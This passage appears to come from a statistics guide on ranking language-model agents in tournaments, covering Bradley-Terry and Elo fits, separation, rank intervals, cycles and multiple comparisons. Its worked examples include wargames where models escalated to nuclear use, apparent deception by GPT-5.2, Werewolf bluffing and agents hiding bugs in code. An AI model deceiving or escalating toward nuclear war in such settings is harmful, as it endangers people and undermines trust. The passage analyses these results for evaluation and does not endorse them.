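Some behaviour either happens in a game or doesn't, and adding effects to a percentage can then push it below 0 or above 100. The logistic version adds them on the log-odds scale instead:

log-odds that *i* does it against *j* = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *g*ᵢⱼ.

A researcher can add terms for the scenario, the deadline and which side the agent plays. With so many terms and so few games, separate estimates would be unreliable, and an agent that showed the behaviour in every game would have an infinite estimated actor effect. A hierarchical model prevents this by *partial pooling*, which pulls each agent's estimate towards the average. The pull is stronger when the agent has played few games or when σ, the standard deviation of the actor effects, is small.

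Claude reached tactical nuclear use or higher (450 or more on the ladder) in 12 of its 14 appearances (86%), Gemini in 11 (79%) and GPT-5.2 in 9 (64%). These differences are too small to support a ranking of aggression. Three identical agents with a true rate of 76%, the average here, would typically produce counts that differ by about as much. Their counts would have a variance of 2.5 on average, and the observed variance is 2.3. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.38 for the difference between Claude and GPT-5.2.

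The amount of partial pooling depends on σ, which is hard to estimate from only three agents, so the results depend heavily on the value the researcher chooses. If we ignore opponents and fix the average at 76%, a σ of 0.5 gives estimates of 80%, 77% and 71%, while a σ of 1 gives 83%, 78% and 67%. The gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is 21 points in the raw data, but it shrinks to 8 points with a σ of 0.5 and 15 points with a σ of 1.

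#### One self-play game, two appearances

The 14 appearances include both sides of each model's game against itself. In self-play, the actor and partner effects belong to the same agent, so the data give only their sum. Two copies of a model might stay calm because the model rarely escalates or because it rarely provokes its opponent. The two appearances are also hardly independent. For both reasons, the social relations model leaves the diagonal of the table empty.

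In Payne's data, excluding self-play raises GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use from 64% to 75% (9 of 12), because neither copy came near tactical use in its one self-play game. Payne reports tactical use by at least one side in 95% of games (20 of 21), so that game must be the exception. In each of the other two self-play games, one or both copies therefore reached tactical use, which leaves Claude with 10 or 11 of 12 when self-play is excluded and Gemini with 9 or 10. GPT-5.2's gap to Claude shrinks to 8 or 17 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 may be level with Gemini.

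The same totals give a rough check on whether nuclear use by one side encouraged it in the other. The 32 cases of nuclear use were spread over 20 games, so both sides used nuclear weapons in 12 games and only one side did in 8. If the two sides had acted independently, each with a 76% chance of nuclear use, the expected numbers would have been about 12 and 8. The totals therefore show no sign of influence, but 21 games could easily be too few to reveal it, and a knockout can end a game before the other side replies.

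To go further, a researcher would have to count crossings separately for each pairing in Payne's game records. Each pairing has only six games, so its estimate would have a standard error of about 17 points.

Payne also suggests a partner effect, in which GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes worked better because its earlier restraint made them unexpected. After GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated on the next turn 2 times out of 7, compared with 1 in 12 for Claude and 1 in 9 for Gemini. But comparing GPT-5.2's 2 of 7 with the other two models' combined 2 of 21 gives a p-value of 0.25, even if every turn counts as independent.

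### What an agent chose and what happened

Which model looks most dangerous depends on the outcome that the researcher counts.

| Appearances out of 14 | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chose strategic nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 0 |

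Claude leads on the first two measures, GPT-5.2 on the third and Gemini on the last. The third and fourth rows differ because of the accident rule. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning (950), and the rule raised it one rung to all-out war. In the other it chose an expanded nuclear campaign (725), and the rule raised it three rungs. Payne explains this in the main text but writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war.

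The second case also shows how an accident can look like deception. On its last turn in that game, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident changed the action to 1,000. Payne lists only the signal and the final action, at the end of a passage on how GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. If Payne's figures for how often each model kept to its signals also use the final action, accidents have made the models look less honest than they were. Accidents could account for at most about 7 percentage points of the overall mismatch, because there were 46 accident turns and the two sides made 658 moves.

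Lower thresholds have the same problem. A model that only moves tactical weapons forward (175) is three rungs below tactical use, so a single bad accident can take it to that level. If a model threatens the opponent's forces (350) on ten turns, with a 10% risk of an accident each time, it has a 65% chance of at least one accident, and any accident from that rung counts as tactical use. State Alpha, the aggressor, had 34 of the 46 accidents because it took more nuclear-level actions, so models would not be comparable unless each played the two sides equally often.

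A tournament should report both the actions an agent chooses and the outcomes that follow. Chosen actions are the better measure of disposition, but outcomes are the better measure of danger, because an agent that keeps stopping one step short of all-out war will sometimes start one when accidents are possible. Accidents can also influence the agent's later choices, because the opponent sees only the escalation, not whether it was intended, and may retaliate, and the agent then responds to that retaliation.

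### Does a disposition carry over to another game?

If an actor effect is a lasting trait of a model, it should reappear against new opponents and in new games. Payne sees parallels between the crises and an earlier study of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

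Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, in which language models made 31,949 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten scripted strategies, such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. These tournaments had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, for 276 matches, and the more successful players then had more copies in the next phase while the others had fewer. After each round, a match had a fixed probability of ending. The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and kept only two scripted players, one of which moved at random. The table gives the share of moves on which each company's model cooperated.

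| Models and chance of ending per round | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player re-added | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three companies, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

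OpenAI's model cooperated more than Google's in all seven tournaments, which is evidence of a stable difference. A sign test on the seven results would overstate that evidence, because the tournaments involved only two pairs of models from these companies. The size of the difference, however, varied widely, from 2 to 94 points.

The opponents also account for part of the 94-point gap. When matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini almost always defected and took over the population. By the last phase, 16 of the 24 players were Gemini, so 120 of the 276 pairings were Gemini against itself. OpenAI's model died out after two phases and 194 decisions. The two models' averages therefore come from play against very different populations.

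Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated a "strategic fingerprint" for each model, which shows how often it cooperates after each of the four possible results of the previous round. In the three-company tournament, Claude cooperated 63% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 9% for Gemini. Comparing how models respond to the same event reduces the opponent's influence on the results.

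But the fingerprints also changed with the opponents. Against the mostly scripted players, with the same 10% chance of ending, OpenAI's newer model had cooperated after only 16% of such betrayals, and Gemini after 3%. Both were about three times as forgiving against other language models. One likely reason is that the fingerprint accounts for only the previous round, whereas the models saw up to 20 earlier moves and could treat a single defection by an otherwise cooperative partner differently from the fifth defection by a random player. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret the change as strategic adaptation. They may be right, but then the stable trait is a more complicated rule than four percentages can capture.

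The parallels with the nuclear crises are weaker than Payne suggests. OpenAI's model was trusting in the prisoner's dilemma and restrained in the crises, at least in those without a deadline. But in the prisoner's dilemma Gemini became ruthless as the future shortened and OpenAI's model did not, while in the crises GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline and Gemini hardly changed. These results don't clearly contradict each other, because a random ending and a known last turn are different conditions. Claude fits worst, since Payne and Alloui-Cros called it the "most forgiving reciprocator" but in the crises it was the calculating hawk. In the later paper, Payne describes the earlier Claude as a "flexible and sophisticated strategist", which makes its behavior in the two studies look more alike than the original description does.

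Claude 3 Haiku also appeared in only one of the seven tournaments. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because someone pairing three models with three descriptions at random would get all three right one time in six. With four models the chance would be one in 24. A convincing test would use the same model versions in both games and have someone match the behaviour to the fingerprints without knowing which model was which.

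### Do ratings depend on the opponents?

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) is a larger test of opponent dependence, in which ten language models played 22 social games, including bargaining, bluffing and hidden-role games such as Werewolves. Its ratings assume that a model's chance of beating an opponent depends only on the difference between the two models' scores, with no relationship effects.

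To check this, He and colleagues sorted each model's opponents into those rated more than 30 points above it, within 30 points of it and more than 30 points below it. Some models had no opponents in one of these ranges, which left 25 groups. In 21 of them, the model's actual win rate was within 2 percentage points of the prediction. They also recalculated each model's rating using only its games against the top three, middle four or bottom three models. The rating moved by 8 points on average, which changes the chance of winning an even match by about one percentage point.

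This is good evidence that these models' overall strength doesn't depend much on whether their opponents are strong or weak. But the figure of 21 out of 25 slightly overstates the agreement, because the ratings come from the same games, and fitting them forces each model's predicted total of wins close to its actual total. The top model, GPT-5-mini, had all its opponents in a single group, so its prediction was almost certain to hold. Grouping also hides differences between individual opponents, since a model could do unusually well against one strong rival and unusually badly against another. The test also pools 18 competitive games, so opposite effects in different games can cancel out.

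It also tests strength rather than disposition. A model may win as often as its rating predicts while lying more to weak opponents than to strong ones. Even if strength ratings depend little on which opponents an agent played, raw win rates may not be comparable. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games against other models but only 37% against itself, because GPT-5-mini villagers were much better at finding werewolves. A rating can adjust for such differences if the agents have played enough of the same opponents.

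## How is a ranking built from few matchups, and how firm is it?

To adjust ratings for opponents, researchers need a model of how results against different opponents fit together. Most arenas use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments that compare two things at a time, such as taste tests. Each agent *i* has a single strength score, βᵢ, and the log-odds that *i* beats *j* equal the difference between their scores:

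log(*p*ᵢⱼ / (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = βᵢ − βⱼ.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers therefore fix one score, or the average, at zero. The *Elo scale*, used in chess, multiplies the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so that a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning and a lead of 100 points to a 64% chance.

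The model assumes there are no effects specific to a pair of agents, so odds multiply along a chain of matchups. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This assumption lets the model compare two agents that have never met, provided they have opponents in common.

Suppose *i* and *j* play *n*ᵢⱼ independent games and *i* wins *y*ᵢⱼ of them. The likelihood of the whole set of results is a product over all the pairs:

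*L* = ∏ *p*ᵢⱼ^(*y*ᵢⱼ) × (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^(*n*ᵢⱼ − *y*ᵢⱼ).

The fitted scores are the ones that make *L* as large as possible. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to βᵢ to zero gives one equation per agent:

Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ = Σⱼ *y*ᵢⱼ.

The left side is agent *i*'s expected number of wins under the model, and the right side is the number it won. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the two sides match for every agent. If every pair plays equally often, the scores rank the agents in the same order as their win totals, but the two orders can differ when agents have different schedules.

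### Fitting Payne's results by hand

In Payne's tournament each pair of models played six games. Claude won 8 of its 12, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. Claude is as far above six wins as Gemini is below, so by symmetry we can set GPT-5.2's score at 0, Claude's at *s* and Gemini's at −*s*. Claude's expected wins must then add up to 8:

6/(1 + e^(−*s*)) + 6/(1 + e^(−2*s*)) = 8.

At *s* = 0.4 the result is 7.7 wins, and at *s* = 0.5 it is 8.1. The solution is *s* = 0.47, so Claude leads Gemini by 0.94, or 163 Elo points, which corresponds to a 72% chance of beating Gemini in a game.

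That lead is a compromise between direct and indirect evidence. Claude's 5–1 series against Gemini would, on its own, put it 280 points ahead. But both models finished 3–3 against GPT-5.2, which on its own suggests they are equal.

The standard error also combines direct and indirect evidence. A series of *n* games carries information *I* = *np*(1 − *p*) about the difference between two scores, which is greatest when the agents are evenly matched. For agents A and C with one common opponent B, the total is

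*I*_AC + (*I*_AB × *I*_BC) / (*I*_AB + *I*_BC),

and the standard error is 1 divided by its square root. Claude and Gemini's own series supplies 1.21 units of information, and their games against GPT-5.2 supply another 0.71. The standard error is therefore 0.72, or 125 Elo points, and the 95% interval for Claude's lead runs from −83 to +408. In terms of winning chances, that is anything from 38% to 91%.

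This is a Wald interval, so it is only approximate with so few games. An interval based on how quickly the likelihood falls from its peak runs from about −70 to +430. With either interval, the tournament doesn't establish that its most successful model is stronger than its least successful one. Even this precision depends on the statistical model being right, because over a third of the information comes from games in which Claude and Gemini did not play each other.

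The order also depends on the mix of conditions. If we fit only the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 comes first, about 180 points ahead of Gemini and 220 ahead of Claude. Claude won its deadline series against Gemini 2–1, but Gemini still ranks higher because it won two of its five games against GPT-5.2, while Claude lost all three of its games against GPT-5.2. These leads are even less certain than those in the overall ranking.

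### Batch fits and running updates

The calculation above uses all the games at once. Chess federations usually update ratings after each game instead:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (actual score − expected score),

where *K* controls how fast ratings move. This gives recent games more weight, which is sensible for people, who improve and decline. A fixed version of a language model with a fixed prompt does neither, so the order of its games should not matter.

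When ratings are updated after each game, the order of the games affects the result. Claude won three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost three with deadlines. Suppose both start with the same rating and *K* is 32. Claude finishes 22 points behind if its wins come first and 22 points ahead if they come last. A batch fit, which uses all six games at once, gives a difference of zero in any order.

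Readers can't tell from the word "Elo" on a leaderboard which method produced the ratings. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) published ratings for the platform's first three games. Its chess ratings are labelled Elo but come from a batch Bradley-Terry fit.

### Draws and seats

The simplest way to include a draw is to count it as half a win for each side, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do for chess. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that this method can work well for estimating strengths, although it violates the model's binomial assumption. It is less suitable for estimating probabilities, because the model assigns no probability to a draw.

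An extension that Davidson proposed in 1970 treats the draw as a third outcome. With π = e^β for each agent, the chances of a win for *i*, a win for *j* and a draw are in the ratio

πᵢ : πⱼ : ν√(πᵢπⱼ).

The extra parameter ν measures how common draws are. Two equal agents draw with probability ν/(2 + ν), and draws become less likely as the gap in strength grows. The fit now matches each agent's expected points to its actual points, and the expected number of draws to the actual number.

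The two methods don't produce comparable Elo gaps. Suppose one agent wins 6 games, draws 12 and loses 2. Counting draws as half-wins gives it 60% of the points and a lead of 70 Elo points. Davidson's model gives it a lead of 191, because it won three times as many games as it lost. A rating therefore needs a note on how it handles draws.

A seat term accounts for games in which one side has an advantage. When *i* has the first seat, the log-odds become βᵢ − βⱼ + η, and an additional equation sets the expected number of first-seat wins equal to the actual number. In Game Arena, the first player won 61.6% of Dark Hex games. If the agents were equally strong, that rate would correspond to a first-seat advantage of 82 points.

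In Payne's crises, the two seats are State Alpha and State Beta, whose forces differ. If one model played the stronger side more often than its rivals, its score in a fit without a seat term would include that advantage. The head-to-head table doesn't show results by side, so a researcher would need the game records to estimate η. Giving each model a separate score for each side would allow for a model that plays one side much better than the other, but would require estimating six scores from 18 games.

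### When an agent never loses

Claude won all six of its open-ended games. A lead of 400 points over both rivals would make that record 56% likely, and a lead of 800 points would make it 94% likely. Every increase in Claude's score raises the likelihood, so no finite score maximizes it, a problem called *separation*.

In 1957 Lester Ford showed that finite scores exist for all the agents unless you can split them into two groups so that one group won every game between the groups. To check a set of results, Butler and Whelan draw an arrow from the winner of each game to the loser. If a path of arrows leads from every agent to every other, all the scores are finite. If a path leads from *i* to *j* but none leads back, the fitted chance that *i* beats *j* is 100%. If no path connects them in either direction, the data don't determine that chance.

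In Payne's open-ended games, Claude beat both Gemini and GPT-5.2 and lost to neither, and Gemini beat GPT-5.2 without losing to it. The fitted model therefore predicts that Claude will always beat Gemini and that Gemini will always beat GPT-5.2, even though the second prediction is based on a single game.

Software may not flag the problem. Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted the model to 262 basketball games from early in the 2014–15 NBA season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard program gave the team a score of −19.24 with a standard error of 845, without warning. Both numbers stand in for infinite values. A naive test based on them gives no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

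#### Three remedies

Kosmidis and Firth add the Jeffreys-prior penalty, half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, to the log-likelihood. The determinant is largest when all the agents have equal scores and shrinks to zero as any score goes to infinity, so the penalised estimates are always finite. With only two agents, the penalty is the same as adding half a win to each side, which turns a 3–0 series into 3.5–0.5. The penalty has no parameter for the researcher to choose.

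A Bayesian analysis instead gives the scores a prior, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. The prior's standard deviation expresses how far apart the researcher expects the agents' scores to be.

The third method adds a small number of imaginary wins, ε, in each direction. An early version added them to every pair, including pairs that never met, which could make the ranking depend on the size of ε. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four competitors in which second and third place swap when ε rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Yan's version adds ε only to pairs that played, and in the same example it gives the same ranking for six values of ε from 0.001 to 2.

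Here is what each remedy makes of Payne's seven open-ended games, in Elo points rounded to the nearest ten.

| Method | Claude's lead over Gemini | Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | infinite | infinite |
| Added wins, ε = 0.1 | 500 | 810 |
| Added wins, ε = 0.5 | 280 | 410 |
| Jeffreys-prior penalty | 330 | 520 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 230 | 320 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 360 | 560 |

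The order is the same under every remedy, but Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 ranges from 320 to 810 points. Seven one-sided games provide very little information about the size of the lead, so the estimate depends mostly on the remedy. The Jeffreys-prior penalty is a reasonable default because nobody can tune it to get a preferred answer. A normal prior is better if earlier tournaments show how widely agents of this kind usually differ in strength.

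A finite score can also look more certain than it is. The Wald interval from the Jeffreys fit for Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 runs from about −150 to +1,180 points. Kosmidis and Firth point out that a schedule of games can produce only a limited number of results, and therefore only a limited number of intervals, all of them finite. If an agent is strong enough, its true score is above every interval the method could produce. For an undefeated agent, the lower limit deserves more attention than the upper one, and the record (6–0) should appear beside the rating.

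### Fifty coding matches

*SWE-Duel* shows how these problems affect a tournament much larger than Payne's. Its 11 agents are built from nine models and three harnesses. On each turn, one agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug in it. The other reviews the code without being told that there is a bug, and wins the turn if its revised version passes every test, including hidden tests for the bug. A match has 30 turns, two on each of 15 projects, and the agent that wins more turns wins the match. The tournament had 50 matches, for a total of 1,500 turns.

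The table shows seven of the 11 agents. Scores are on the log-odds scale, and records give wins, draws and losses. The last column gives each agent's rank if every turn counts as a separate contest.

| Agent | Matches | Score (95% interval) | Rank interval | Place by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 8–1–1 | 2.82 (1.30 to 9.48) | 1–5 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mini-swe-agent | 8–0–2 | 2.46 (1.10 to 8.95) | 1–6 | 1 |
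| GPT-5.5, mini-swe-agent | 5–3–1 | 2.13 (−0.57 to 6.95) | 1–7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 5–1–3 | 1.50 (−0.61 to 5.87) | 1–7 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 2–2–6 | −1.41 (−6.91 to 1.33) | 7–9 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, mini-swe-agent | 1–2–7 | −2.60 (−12.57 to −1.33) | 8–11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, mini-swe-agent | 0–1–4 | −4.55 (−12.57 to −2.45) | 9–11 | 11 |

No two adjacent agents in the full ranking can be distinguished at the 95% level. The intervals are also lopsided. The leader's extends 1.5 below its score and 6.7 above it, and the last-placed agent's extends much further below its score than above it.

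Separation explains the shape of the intervals, which come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the 50 matches. The leader drew one match and lost one, and both are missing from 13% of resamples. In those resamples it wins every match it plays, so it has no finite score. Since 13% is well over 2.5%, the upper limit of its 95% interval should be infinite, and 9.48 is presumably where the fitting software stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro's only draw is missing from 36% of resamples, and in those it loses every match it plays.

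The tournament separates broad groups. Claude Opus 4.8 finished second with the harness mini-swe-agent and eighth with Claude Code, and the two rank intervals don't overlap, which is some evidence that the harness matters for this model. But in a separate tournament, three other models each played with all three harnesses, and agents won 52%, 50% and 48% of turns depending on the harness. The intervals were about 17 points wide, much larger than the differences between those win rates.

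### What a single result leaves out

A match won by 16 turns to 14 counts the same as one won 30–0. GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI ranks first on matches, but it won them by smaller margins than second-placed Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent, so it won fewer turns overall (165 of 300, against 174).

Counting turns uses the margin of each match, but the observations are again dependent because several opponents face the same hidden bug. *SWE-Duel* therefore resamples whole tasks instead of turns. The turn-level rank intervals are 1–9 for GPT-5.5 with Codex CLI and 1–8 for Claude Opus 4.8 with mini-swe-agent, wider than the match-level intervals despite 30 times as many observations. One reason is that the reviewer won 88% of turns, whoever was playing, so a single turn is usually weak evidence of which agent is better. The turn-level model, as *SWE-Duel* describes it, also has no term for the role,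 which pulls the scores closer together.

The choice of how to treat missing tasks matters even more. When an agent failed to produce a valid task, its opponent won the turn automatically, which happened on 281 of the 1,500 turns. Dropping those turns lifts Nemotron 3 Ultra from ninth place to third, though nine of Nemotron's ten wins as the bug's author came from a single task. The automatic wins belong in the ranking if it is meant to measure the ability to create and solve tasks, but not if it is meant to measure how difficult an agent's valid tasks are.

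Game Arena's poker results show a similar gap between how many opponents a model beats and how much it wins overall. Grok 4 had the third-highest profit among ten models but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its profit came from large margins in favourable pairings.

In Payne's tournament, a knockout on turn 4 counts the same as a narrow territorial lead at the deadline. A model of the final territory would use more of the data, but it would have to account for knockouts, which end the game before the margin can grow. It would also measure something slightly different from strength, because the agents were trying to win, not to maximize their margin.

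### Rank intervals

A *rank interval* is the range of places an agent could hold in a ranking, given the data. One way to build it is to compute an interval for the agent's lead over each opponent. An opponent is clearly stronger or weaker if that interval excludes zero. If *a* opponents are clearly stronger and *b* are clearly weaker, the agent's place among *n* agents is between 1 + *a* and *n* − *b*. The intervals for the leads must all hold at once, which requires a correction for multiple comparisons. For Payne's three models, every interval includes zero even without that correction, so each model's rank interval is 1–3.

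The games still provide some evidence about which agent is strongest. Under a flat prior, each of the three agents started with a 33% chance of being the strongest over Payne's mix of games. After the tournament, using a normal approximation, Claude has about a 71% chance, GPT-5.2 has 23% and Gemini has 6%. With so few agents, these probabilities are more useful than the rank intervals, although they depend on the prior.

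*SWE-Duel* uses the bootstrap instead. It ranks the agents again in each resample and takes the middle 95% of each agent's ranks. This is easy, but the resamples start from the observed order, so they can make a lucky agent's lead look too secure when several agents are nearly equal.

Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, derive rank intervals from a theory of how Bradley-Terry scores vary. They prove that the error in an agent's score is approximately

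(actual wins − expected wins) / Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ),

where the expected wins and the probabilities come from the true scores. The standard error is therefore about 1/√(Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)). The formula explains why games against much weaker opponents hardly help to place an agent, since *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero.

The proof assumes that the number of agents grows while their strengths stay within a limited range, and the three agents in Payne's tournament are far too few. For Claude's score there, with the average score fixed at zero, the formula gives a standard error of 0.62, while the full calculation gives 0.41. With 11 equally matched agents that all play each other equally often, the formula's standard error would be only 10% too high. But the assumption of a limited range also fits poorly in a tournament like *SWE-Duel*, where some agents almost never win.

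Even large tournaments can leave the order of neighbouring agents uncertain. In Game Arena's chess, Gemini 3 Pro Preview led Gemini 3 Flash Preview by 28 points after each had played about 400 games. When the games began from 20 popular openings instead of the usual starting position, Flash led by 10 points. The published intervals for the two ratings are about 200 points wide, but comparing them directly would be wrong. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fix the weakest model's rating at zero, so every other rating is a lead over that model, and uncertainty about the weakest model widens all the intervals together. Comparing the two Gemini models requires an interval for the difference between their ratings.

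### Cycles

A ranking puts the agents in order, but the results may form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If the true strengths form such a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, no ranking can describe them. A Bradley-Terry model fit to three agents in a perfectly symmetrical cycle would give all three the same score, hiding the cycle.

Cycles also arise easily by chance. Suppose three equal agents play series with an odd number of games and no draws. The three series have eight equally likely combinations of winners. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so a quarter of such tournaments produce one. Ten equal agents form 120 groups of three, and on average about 30 of those groups will be cycles. The chance of no cycles is about one in ten million.

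Results can form a cycle by chance even when the agents differ in strength. Suppose A beats B in 60% of games, B beats C in 60%, and A beats C in 69%, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. If each pair plays a best-of-three series, the three results form a cycle 19% of the time. Such a cycle is therefore almost no evidence that the agents' true strengths are cyclic.

*SWE-Duel* reports a cycle in its comparison of harnesses. Claude Code beat Codex CLI by 46 turns to 44, Codex CLI beat mini-swe-agent 46–44, and mini-swe-agent beat Claude Code 49–41. The paper sensibly attributes this cycle to noise.

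Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for cycles in 31,472 games of Werewolf between eight models. In Werewolf, two secret werewolves try to outlast six villagers, who vote to remove suspects. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often one had a better result than the other. These comparisons ranked the eight models in a single order, with no cycles.

They then repeated the count on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Samples of the full size contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained 2.048. One game can give up to 12 comparisons between a werewolf and a villager, so even 1,000 games may give more than 400 comparisons per pair. These comparisons are not independent, but the result still shows how much data it can take to eliminate false cycles.

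The Werewolf data are good evidence against cycles in overall results, but they pool all the roles. Model A might be especially good at deceiving model B, while B has the advantage in a different role, and the two effects could cancel out. A ranking without cycles also doesn't prove that the Bradley-Terry model gives the right odds.

The poker results give more reason to suspect that particular pairings matter. GPT-5 mini had by far the heaviest losses of the ten models, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It lost to the other seven. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and the two Gemini models were the most likely to fold to such a raise, which plausibly explains its wins against them. If either Gemini model won most of its matches against any of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini, the poker results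 contain a cycle. Each pair played 20,000 hands, so the 65% is unlikely to be luck.

#### Testing for a real cycle

For three agents, a simple test adds up the log-odds around the loop. Under the Bradley-Terry model the sum is zero, because

(β_A − β_B) + (β_B − β_C) + (β_C − β_A) = 0.

The test of the Bradley-Terry model's fit sums log(wins/losses) over the three series. The variance of that sum is the total of 1/wins + 1/losses over the same series. In Payne's tournament, Claude's 5–1 series against Gemini adds log 5, or 1.61, and the two 3–3 series add 0. The standard error is 1.59, so the p-value is about 0.31. The results fit the model well enough, but 18 games would be unlikely to reveal a poor fit. The test needs at least one win and one loss for each agent in every series.

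For the *SWE-Duel* harnesses, the sum is 0.27 with a standard error of 0.37, even if every turn counts as independent.

With three or more agents, a researcher can compare the actual wins in each series with the wins the model predicts. If all *n* agents play each other, this test has (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 1 for three agents and 45 for eleven. A poor fit shows that something beyond each agent's single score affects the results, such as a relationship effect or a missing seat term. It does not show that there is a cycle, because A might beat C less often than the model predicts and still be the stronger agent.

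Establishing a cycle requires separate evidence from each of its three series that the winner is stronger. If the researcher named the cycle and its direction in advance, a one-sided test at the 5% level for each series is enough. In six-game series, this requires three 6–0 sweeps, since a 5–1 result has a one-sided p-value of 0.11. A researcher who finds a cycle by searching the results should run new games between the same three agents and test only the new results.

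## What happens when many comparisons are made at once?

Searching the results for cycles involves many comparisons, and so does finding out which agent came first. Three agents make 3 pairs, but the 11 agents in *SWE-Duel* make 55. Comparing the pairs under more conditions or on more behaviours multiplies the number of tests. Payne saved 90 fields of data per turn and counted how often each of three models crossed four nuclear thresholds. Comparing each pair of models at each threshold, with and without a deadline, would take 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 tests. With 11 agents it would take 440, and if the agents were all identical, tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce 22 false differences on average.

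### The best of three identical agents

Even a league table involves multiple comparisons, because readers single out the leader after seeing the results. Suppose three identical agents play six games per pair, as in Payne's tournament. The 18 games can turn out in 2¹⁸ = 262,144 equally likely ways, so we can count how many produce an impressive leader.

An agent named in advance wins at least 8 of its 12 games 19.4% of the time. Adding this chance for all three agents gives 58.2%, but that sum counts twice the 1.9% of tournaments in which two agents both reach eight wins. The chance that at least one agent reaches eight wins is therefore 56.3%.

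| Record or better | Agent named in advance | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 8–4 | 19% | 56% |
| 9–3 | 7% | 22% |
| 10–2 | 1.9% | 5.8% |
| 11–1 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Claude's 8–4 record is therefore ordinary for a leader. When three identical agents play, the leader wins 7.8 of its 12 games on average, or 65%, and Claude won 67%. Its four-win lead over last-place Gemini is also ordinary, since identical agents produce a gap of four or more wins between first and last place in 47% of tournaments. To be significant at the 5% level, the gap would have to be at least eight wins, such as when one agent finishes 10–2 and another 2–10.

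### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher runs *m* tests and declares *R* differences, of which *V* are false. The *familywise error rate* is the chance of making at least one false declaration:

FWER = P(*V* ≥ 1).

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of declarations that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no declarations:

FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)].

An analysis that declares 20 differences and gets one wrong has made a familywise error, but only 5% of its discoveries are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that the familywise error rate and the false discovery rate are equal when no real differences exist, since every declaration is then false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is lower.

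When m independent tests are run at the 5% level and there are no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive (the familywise error rate) is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. That is 14% for 3 tests, 64% for 20 and 94% for 55. The rate can be lower when the tests share data. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairs appeared to differ in 19.2% of 2,000 runs, compared with 26.5% for independent tests, because each model's score is used in three of the six comparisons.

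In a head-to-head tournament, each series has its own games, so this overlap disappears. Even so, three six-game series have a familywise error rate of 9% rather than 14%, because only a sweep is significant and equal agents produce a sweep 3.1% of the time.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose a researcher compares two agents on five behaviours and gets the p-values in this invented table, four of which are below 0.05. The other columns give each correction's threshold and whether the researcher may declare a difference.

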